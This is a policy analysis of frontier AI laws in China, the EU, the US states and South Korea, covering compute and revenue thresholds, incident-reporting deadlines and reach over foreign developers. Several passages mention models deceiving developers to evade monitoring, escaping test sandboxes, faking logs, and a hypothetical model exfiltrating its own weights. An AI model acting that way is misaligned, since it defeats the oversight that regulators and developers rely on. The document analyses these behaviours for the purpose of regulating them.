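Policy documents cover a wider range of risks than the tests do. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee responsible for the national standard published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and the use of AI to make weapons. But the framework is guidance and adds no step to the filing procedure. The CAC and two other agencies have also issued opinions on AI agents. According to *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing the safety of agents, regulators in sensitive sectors are to decide where companies may use agents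 and to impose measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. Those measures would come closer to addressing the risks that worry Western legislators, but regulators have not yet written them.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the existing assessments and monitoring could be extended to more severe threats. That seems right for testing. Officials already have access to models before release and reject some of them, so adding questions about pathogens or software exploits would be fairly easy. Judging the answers would take scarcer expertise, and with 133 new filings in two months, officials probably can't examine many models in depth. Extending the system to models in training or in-house use would be harder still, because Article 2 excludes both.

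### The Cybersecurity Law and the planned AI law

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, and added an article on AI. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the change as requiring ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments. The wording that *Boiling the Frog* quotes from Article 20 directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation". This gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules, but by itself it doesn't seem to impose new duties on developers at any stage. The amendment also extended the law to foreigners who endanger the security of China's networks.

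China had not enacted a general AI law by October 2026, though one had been expected for years. In 2023 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, circulated a draft with provisions aimed at frontier AI, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). The State Council also added a comprehensive AI law to its legislative plan in 2023.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The existing national standard already covers part of that cycle, from the choice of training data to updates after launch, but it supports the filing of public services, so a developer that never opens such a service has no filing to lose. For the new standards to bind that developer during training or internal use, the legislation would have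 to narrow the exclusion in Article 2 or create a separate duty, perhaps with a compute threshold to exempt universities and small companies.

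## Triggers tied to the developer and triggers tied to the model

Some frontier AI duties depend on a fact about a model, such as its training compute, and others on a fact about its developer, such as revenue. The difference affects when a duty can begin and whether it continues between releases. This has mattered more since December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the US state laws and South Korea's law.

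| Law | What has to qualify | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The model | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| California, New York, Illinois | The model and, for most duties, the company | More than 10^26 FLOP, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| South Korea | The model | At least 10^26 FLOP, the most advanced technology, and a widespread risk |
| China | The service | Open to the public and able to influence opinion |

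### What follows for timing

A duty tied to a model requires a point at which the law begins to cover the model. For the example model, coverage begins on 9 February 2027 in the EU, on 25 April under the literal reading of California's law, and probably at the August release in South Korea. China's trigger, the opening of a public service, is easier to date.

A duty tied to a company can apply every day. Once the example developer is a large frontier developer, it must keep a framework published and an internal channel open for whistleblowers, even in a month when it trains and releases nothing. California's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no end date, so the developer would still be one in 2030 even if it trained only small models after 2027. It would count as large in any year if its revenue the year before was high enough.

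The state laws are only partly company-based, however, because a company's framework has to cover only its frontier models. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). A duty to monitor every agent that a covered company runs would also cover unfinished models, without anyone having to decide when one becomes a frontier model.

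### Who escapes

A company with $50 billion in revenue can train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and owe no transparency report on it in any of the three states. If the company has never trained a larger model, it isn't a frontier developer. The same model's training compute would be nine times the EU threshold.

A start-up, by contrast, could train the example model while falling below the revenue test. The main training run takes 84 million chip-hours, or $168 million at $2 an hour, and a start-up can raise that from investors long before it earns $500 million a year. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would need no framework and no summaries of internal use, although its weights would be just as attractive to thieves. California widened this gap while the bill was in the legislature. Lawmakers raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents'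 concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025).

The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue. Suppose the example developer earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $3 billion in 2027. When it releases the model on 19 August 2027, it is still legally a small developer. It becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, 135 days after the release, and the Illinois audit duty starts 90 days later, on 31 March. Using the previous year's revenue gives companies certainty, since they know their status on the first day of the year. But AI companies can grow very quickly, and the delay falls in the year when a company's first successful model reaches the most new users.

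### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should apply to companies based on the companies' own characteristics. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A spending threshold would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, and including planned spending would cover developers in the year they spend the money rather than the year after.

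Their main reason is that companies change more slowly than models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think California's vetoed SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Models of this kind also perform better when they reason for longer, and training compute doesn't measure that improvement. The companies at the frontier, five to ten of them in the United States, were much the same before and after the release.

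Some dangers come from the developer as a whole rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such thefts. It might also own one model that is a skilled agent and another with extensive knowledge of pathogens, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to avoid defining a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly fine-tune and combine old ones. They suggest that a company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running, and report major decisions in between. They compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the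 factory, so it makes sense to regulate drugs individually.

Companies could try to evade a spending test by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The state laws deal with the same problem by counting affiliates' revenue.

The objection that dangerous models may come from companies the law doesn't cover is harder to answer. If a model well behind the frontier can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer may have spent far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

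A spending test also shares a weakness with compute thresholds, because better methods let developers achieve the same abilities with less money. It also sets no date for officials to examine a given model. Under the Ball and Ramakrishnan scheme, the company would largely decide which of its decisions were major enough to report. A company-based trigger therefore seems right for security, internal controls and in-house use, but releasing a model should still trigger a separate duty.

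The two tests would probably work better if meeting either one were enough. The states require both a large model and a large company, so a developer that lacks either one avoids most of the duties. A law that applied to any developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP or research spending above $1 billion would cover both a start-up with a large model and a rich company with efficient models. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention combinations of this kind and call a mixed trigger a sensible intermediate step. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion and more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI. It also has a separate requirement about what the company's systems can do.

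### The weakening of compute as a measure

Compute thresholds made the most sense when larger training runs reliably produced better models. Regulators could then roughly predict a model's capabilities, and could find its developer by tracking chips and energy, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* points out.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published these figures on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, according to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. A developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, though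 it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the example model with 10^26 FLOP about ten weeks after its release, and with 10^25 FLOP after about 18 months.

The state laws count the compute used for later modifications of a preceding model, so a model's legal total can be higher than the figure for one run. A new Claude model could therefore be covered, even though most appear to fall outside the laws. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, continues training it a year later with another 3 × 10^25, and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. No single stage reaches the threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the finished model is a frontier model.

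*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, clarified that the company's figures include post-training. It is unclear whether they also include the compute of earlier models. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and a commenter in the same thread guesses that the larger Fable and Mythos models used more than 10^26 FLOP. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer.

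The state laws' transparency reports and South Korea's safety duties don't apply to a model whose total compute stays below 10^26 FLOP. The EU's systemic-risk duties still apply if the model used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate it as a systemic-risk model if it used less. China's filing requirement for public chatbots applies regardless of compute.

### The example model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP

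Suppose the example developer finds better methods and gets the same abilities from 8 × 10^25 FLOP, including post-training. It uses 20,000 chips instead of 35,000, so the training and release dates stay the same. Total compute passes 10^25 FLOP on 15 February 2027, six days later than before.

| Law | If this is the developer's largest model so far | If the developer already has a model above 10^26 FLOP |
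|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice by 1 February, other duties as before | The same |
| California | No duties | Framework and whistleblower duties continue, but no report on this model |
| New York | No duties | Framework and disclosure statement for the older model only |
| Illinois | No duties | Disclosure statement and, from 2028, framework and audit for the older model only |
| South Korea | No safety duties under Article 32 | The same |
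| China, for a Guangzhou developer | Filing before the service opens | The same |

The model is as dangerous as it was at 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. How American law treats it now depends on what else the developer has trained. Even a developer with an older frontier model can leave this one out of its framework. Such a developer's covered employees could still report a danger from the model under California's whistleblower rules, which have no compute threshold.

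The model can also become a frontier model after its release. If the developer adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning to the latest version every month from September 2027, the total passes the 10^26 FLOP threshold with the seventh update, in March 2028. If the developer instead fine-tunes the August version each month, no version passes that threshold. Customers might not notice a difference between the two approaches.

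### Distillation

A small model distilled from a larger one can gain much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's December 2025 law treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP on the example developer's chips, less than 4% of the ordinary threshold.

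The March 2026 amendment replaced that clause with California's definition, which does not mention distillation. There is only a weak argument that the large model is a "preceding foundation model" whose compute counts, because the developer of a distilled model trains a separate model rather than modifying the large one. The EU's count also leaves out the large model's training.

Company-based rules help when a large developer distils its own model, because the developer is already covered. They help less when a small company distils someone else's model. That company may have no frontier model of its own and little revenue, and the original model's safeguards may not carry over to the copy. Under New York's old clause, such a copy would have counted as a frontier model. But the December law's main duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute, so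 a small company would probably have been exempt from them.

### How each law lets its threshold change

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. South Korea sets its threshold in an enforcement decree, which the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly.

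The American states made their definitions and thresholds harder to change. The California Legislature's text of SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, subject to a board's approval. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a large developer, but the legislature removed that power and left only a yearly recommendation from the California Department of Technology, which lawmakers can ignore. The department considered public comments only if it received them before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's article. New York and Illinois also put their thresholds in statutes, so changing them will presumably take an amendment.

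A federal law that let an agency adjust the threshold would have to grant that power clearly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two relevant changes in Supreme Court doctrine. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of major importance.

The most prominent proposal in 2026 was to lower the threshold. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, as 机器之心 reports, and in the autumn it gave a draft bill to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company's head of federal affairs said the draft translated existing proposals into legislative language.

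David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that some frontier models were at less than ten times the threshold. Sacks still has a point about the future, because small companies will pass 10^25 FLOP as chips get cheaper. Adding a spending or revenue test to the lower threshold would exempt most of them.

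### Capability tests instead of compute

In 2026, much of the debate about better measures focused on when AI companies should slow their own development, but legislators could use the same measures as triggers. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and lower is better. A developer can measure it before post-training starts, so a duty based on it could apply well before release.

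Kaplan finds loss useful for research but objects to basing a limit on it, because it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse without giving up much revenue, since customers don't pay for low loss. They could get a worse score on the index only by spoiling their product or lying. Kaplan would track loss together with capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

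Capability scores come late. For the example model, final scores are available only around 10 June 2027, when post-training ends and internal use begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure as those abilities improve.

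Some of the newest proposals would regulate an activity. The California Governor's summary of the state's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, the full automation of AI research, includes no compute threshold. The baseline standards in the same proposals would apply to all AI companies, which, taken literally, would also remove the revenue test. In Congress, Representative Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

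An activity may be no easier to define than a capability. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, and full automation may arrive too gradually for anyone to say when it happened. None of these measures gives a result before training starts, so legislators who want a notice in January 2027 still have to rely on a compute estimate or the company's size.

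## How fast incidents must be reported, and when the clock starts

An incident can happen at any stage of a model's life, so a duty to report incidents doesn't depend on a compute forecast or a release date. The deadlines range from one hour for operators of critical information infrastructure in China to 15 days in California. A deadline applies only if the event legally counts as an incident, and in the three US states it often doesn't, even when someone steals a frontier model's weights.

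| Law | What counts | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | Identifying the incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
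| EU | Serious incident | Learning that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| South Korea | Safety incident, as the developer defines it | Learning of the incident | 24 hours | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China | Cybersecurity incident above the lowest grade | Discovering or learning of the incident | 4 hours for most companies | Provincial internet regulator |

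In all three states, the reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

### Critical safety incidents in the US states

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
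- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it

The New York State Senate adopted the same list, and Illinois's definitions closely follow those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In California and New York, a fall in the value of a company's equity does not count as damage, even if a developer's shares collapse after a theft.

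Only the deception category requires no actual harm. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* and the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, both leave it out of their summaries of the law. The category excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, so an agent that fakes its logs during a hacking test could still fall within it. KQED overstates this when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. The harder condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law does not explain this phrase, and the developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met.

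The 24-hour rule has a strange gap because it applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. Theft of model weights and loss of control can qualify only after someone has died or been injured. If a terrorist group stole a model's weights and announced an attack for the next day, the 24-hour clock wouldn't start, because the theft would not yet have injured anyone.

### What starts the clock

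California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, but the law does not define discovery. A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when it has confirmed every element of the legal definition, including the injury.

In New York, the clock can start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The earlier date probably applies. A company normally has the facts before it makes a formal determination, so the reference to reasonable belief would have almost no effect if the company could choose the later date. Capitol News Illinois says the Illinois clock starts when the developer identifies the incident. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* names the two offices that must receive the report.

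Under the EU code, the clock starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. A company can know about an attack for days before it connects the attack to its own model. The code therefore requires signatories to look for incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They must follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. The state laws require large developers to describe how they identify incidents but set no minimum standard, so a company may get more time to report if its monitoring is poor.

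### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It gives no number of days. The code of practice sets the deadline for the first report by type of harm:

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
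| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is longer for a death than for a data theft. It can take a while to establish whether a model contributed to a death, whereas officials may still be able to limit the damage from a breach if they hear about it quickly.

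The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective measures. For a provider that hasn't signed the code, the only deadline is the Act's "without undue delay", though the Commission may well use the code's periods to judge whether a report was late.

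Theft of weights is therefore reportable in the EU even if it injures nobody. Deception is not on the code's list, so the European definition is narrower than the American one in that respect. If a model fakes its logs and does nothing else, the company does not have to file an incident report under the code, but it may have to repeat its risk assessment and update its model report, because near misses can require that.

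### South Korea and China

South Korea's 24-hour deadline comes from non-binding guidelines that let the developer define what counts as an incident, so whether a theft of model weights qualifies depends partly on the definition the developer wrote beforehand. The deadline also probably doesn't apply before a model is released in Korea.

China has no incident rule specific to frontier models, but companies that run networks there must follow the Administrative Measures for National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since 1 November 2025. The Measures sort incidents into four grades and require reports on the top three. An incident reaches the lowest reportable grade if, for example, it causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or exposes the personal data of more than a million people.

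Most companies have four hours to report an incident, and operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour. A company that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. It must send a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. These rules protect networks, so they would probably not cover a model that deceives its developer without causing a breach.

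### Weights stolen on a Monday

Suppose the example developer discovers at noon on Monday 12 July 2027 that an intruder has copied the example model's weights. Staff have been using the model for a month, its release is more than five weeks away, and the theft has injured nobody.

Now change one fact. The thieves have already used the model to disable a hospital's computers, injuring a patient, and the developer learns of this at the same moment as the theft. The deadlines are:

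| Law | Nobody injured | One patient injured |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | 27 July |
| New York | No report | Noon on Thursday 15 July |
| Illinois | No report | Noon on Thursday 15 July |
| EU | Saturday 17 July | Saturday 17 July |
| South Korea | Probably no report before release | Probably no report before release |
| China, for a Guangzhou developer | 4 p.m. on Monday | 4 p.m. on Monday |

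A single injury, even a minor one, makes the theft reportable in all three states. If the thieves seem about to attack another hospital, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by noon on Tuesday. The EU deadline could be as early as Wednesday 14 July if the damage to the hospital counted as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Without an injury, California would get no report of the theft, however short its deadline. That is a more serious problem than a long deadline, because stolen weights are most dangerous while the thieves can still use them.

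The EU date applies only if the developer has signed the code and plans a European release, and if the Commission is right to apply the incident duty from the day a model passes 10^25 FLOP. A company that reads the Act's research exclusion broadly would say it had no duty to report before August. The Chinese date also depends on how the loss is valued. The Guangzhou developer still has its own copy of the weights and could claim that it has lost nothing. But the main training run used about $168 million worth of chip time, so it would be hard to convince officials that the loss was below 5 million yuan.

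If there had instead been no intruder, and the model had copied its own weights to an outside server and falsified its logs to hide this, the EU deadline would still be five days. The states might now require a report even though nobody was hurt, because the model deceived its developer, and having a frontier model on an unknown server outside the developer's control fairly clearly increases catastrophic risk.

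Reporting duties also depend on the model's size. If its total compute were only 8 × 10^25 FLOP, none of the three states would require a report, even if the theft led to a death. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. This is a practical concern. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told California legislators that one of the models in the company's security incidents was not a frontier model, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

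### Short clocks and long ones

The argument for a short reporting deadline is that it gives authorities early warning. Thieves can copy stolen model weights again within hours, and other developers may be running the same vulnerable software. An authority that learns of the theft promptly can warn those developers and involve the police, but after 15 days it can do little more than learn lessons for future incidents.

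A longer deadline gives the developer time to find out what happened. In the first hours, its engineers may not know whether they are looking at a theft, a logging error or a colleague's forgotten backup, and the people who would write the report are often the same people who need to contain the breach. Officials who receive many false alarms may also start to take reports less seriously.

These are good reasons to keep the first report short, but they don't justify California's 15-day deadline. The state asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use, and the developer can amend the report later. A developer can write that much within New York's 72 hours. False alarms are also unlikely to overwhelm California while its definition of an incident covers so few events.

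Premature reports would be a more serious concern if states widened the definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 study, defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which would include the Monday theft. It draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and discusses near-miss reporting and voluntary channels as well as mandatory thresholds. A sensible rule might require a brief notice of any theft of frontier weights within 72 hours and allow several weeks for near misses, since the main purpose of reporting those is to learn from them.

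### Federal reports in place of state ones

A developer may eventually be able to report incidents to the federal government instead of to California. Under the state's provision, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

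A developer that chooses this route must declare it to the state. From then on, breaking the federal standard also violates SB 53. Guidance documents qualify, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a company that opts in.

California does not require that reports made under the federal rule also go to the state, so its officials might no longer learn of incidents at companies based there. New York has a similar provision but requires developers to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when they file it. A federal deadline of ten days would be acceptable under California's provision but probably not under New York's, since New York's own limit is 72 hours. The Illinois provision covers the whole act, not just incident reports.

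California does not appear to have designated any federal standard so far. It could designate the federal task force's October 2026 instruction to report incidents only if the instruction's requirements were at least about as strict as the state's.

### Reports received so far

California has had an incident portal since SB 53 took effect, and both developers and members of the public can use it. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave no number. He said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold.

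Snow had already told legislators, according to a CalMatters transcript, that the state knew of the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta from voluntary public disclosure. The office had since briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties. It later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That is a reasonable aim for a law about catastrophic risk, but the state's advisers now want to expand incident reporting. Their recommendations, which the Governor of California published in November, follow dozens of cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. New York and Illinois will start receiving reports in 2027, and New York's first annual summary is due in 2028. California's first summary, due from 1 January 2027, may show whether any developer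 has reported a critical safety incident.

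## Why laws triggered by market placement reach foreign developers

The EU, South Korea and China can impose duties on an AI developer that has no office, staff or computers in their territory, because their rules apply when the developer offers its model there. Governments regulate imported cars and medicines the same way. They control entry to their markets, so they can set conditions for entry without having power over the place where the company made the product.

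A law that regulates training normally applies only if the developer, its data centre or its engineers are in the territory. The reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 followed this limit, so it did not cover foreign companies that trained their models abroad.

Laws triggered by market placement reach more foreign developers than laws triggered by training or internal use, but they don't apply until the model is released. A developer that never sells in Europe has few or no obligations under EU law, however dangerous its model is.

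### The EU's rule and its representative

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is established. The 2026 amendments did not change this rule, as the marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows.

The same article is broader for AI systems, the products that companies build on models, because it also covers foreign companies that provide or use a system whose output is used in the EU. A London recruitment agency that uses an AI system to rank candidates for a client in Madrid could fall under the Act even if nobody supplied that system in the EU. Models have no equivalent rule, so a model's developer does not come under the frontier duties merely because someone in the EU reads the output of an American system built on it.

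The law firm Freshfields also points out that the Act recognises importers and distributors of AI systems but not of models. If a foreign system breaks the rules, officials can turn to the European company that imported it, but for a foreign model they can turn only to the provider and its representative.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, in writing, before it places a model on the market. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years, and answers the AI Office alongside or instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. This could give officials an early warning, although the provider chooses the representative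 and presumably pays it.

The example developer's representative must keep the model's documentation until August 2037. The developer doesn't need a representative for the notice due on 1 February. Unless it already has a representative for an older model, the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact while the new model is in training.

### Korea's representative and China's power to block

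South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea (Cooley, 2026). Because this test is based on effects, the Act as written could cover harm from a model that nobody sells in Korea. But the safety duties for the largest models probably start only when the developer offers the model there.

A foreign company must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four conditions. The International Trade Administration lists them as total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), an average of a million Korean users a day, or an earlier fine for ignoring an order from the ministry. The representative's tasks are narrower than in the EU, according to the lawyer's column *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (2026), published by iNews24:

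| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint one | Any foreign provider of a systemic-risk model | Foreign AI companies that meet one of four conditions |
| Main tasks | Check compliance, keep documents, answer the AI Office | Submit safety results, ask whether AI is high-impact, support the duties for high-impact AI |
| If something goes wrong | The representative must resign if the provider breaks the rules | The representative's violations count as the company's own |
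| Fine for not appointing one | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 20 million won (about $13,000) |

The Korean fine, which is the same for a first violation as for a third, has not produced quick compliance. According to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, the ministry announced in September 2025 that companies such as OpenAI and Google would need local representatives. By August 2026 only Anthropic had finished the procedure, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not completed one.

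ZDNet Korea reports that the companies were already talking to the ministry through other channels and did not consider the filing urgent, and that some may be waiting to see whether the National Assembly changes the rules, so defiance is probably not the main reason they haven't filed. The ministry thinks a Korean subsidiary does not remove the need for a representative if the foreign headquarters runs the service. Korea's competition regulator has taken a firmer line under a separate e-commerce law. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reports that the regulator wants Apple, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI to appoint representatives by 21 January 2027 and may immediately investigate companies that fail to comply.

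China relies on blocking to enforce its rules against foreign services. Its Interim Measures cover generative AI services that companies offer from abroad to the public in mainland China. Under Article 20, the internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules. The Interim Measures do not require a local representative. Companies start the filing procedure with a provincial regulator, so one without a Chinese office has no obvious place to apply.

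Blocking works even against a company with no money or staff in the country, whereas a fine may not. But blocking requires a national system for filtering the internet, which few democracies would want to build for this purpose.

### New York's clause and California's silence

New York's RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The words "in part" make this test broad. A few engineers in Manhattan working on the example model, or one New York customer, would probably be enough. The text from the New York State Senate also requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that have filed their disclosure statements, so customers will be able to see which companies have not filed.

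California's SB 53 has no such clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* notes that California courts generally presume that state law does not apply outside the state. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), for example, the state's Supreme Court applied California's overtime rules to Colorado and Arizona residents for the days they worked in California.

The presumption would not help the example developer much if it rented a data centre in Texas. Its managers would still plan the training in California, where they would also write, publish and send the documents that most of its duties require. A company in Paris has a better argument, because it can say that its conduct during training is for France to regulate. Its release in California is still clearly an event within the state, so it must publish a transparency report by the day of release.

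Suppose two companies train the example model on the same schedule, each with the required revenue and no earlier frontier model, and both plan to release it worldwide on 19 August 2027. One has all its staff and chips in the territory, and the other has only customers there. Their first duties for the model fall on these dates:

| Law | Staff and chips in the territory | Only customers there |
|---|---|---|
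| EU | 1 February | 1 February |
| California | 1 February | Probably 19 August |
| New York | 1 February | 19 August |
| South Korea | 19 August, on the most likely reading | 19 August |
| China | Before the service opens | Before the service opens |

The American states are the only places where location changes when a law applies. The EU's notice is unusual because it is due during training but is required only if the developer plans to sell the model.

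### Can one state regulate conduct in another?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not interfere with that trade too much, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. An AI company could argue that New York violates it by setting conditions for a model trained in California on chips in Texas.

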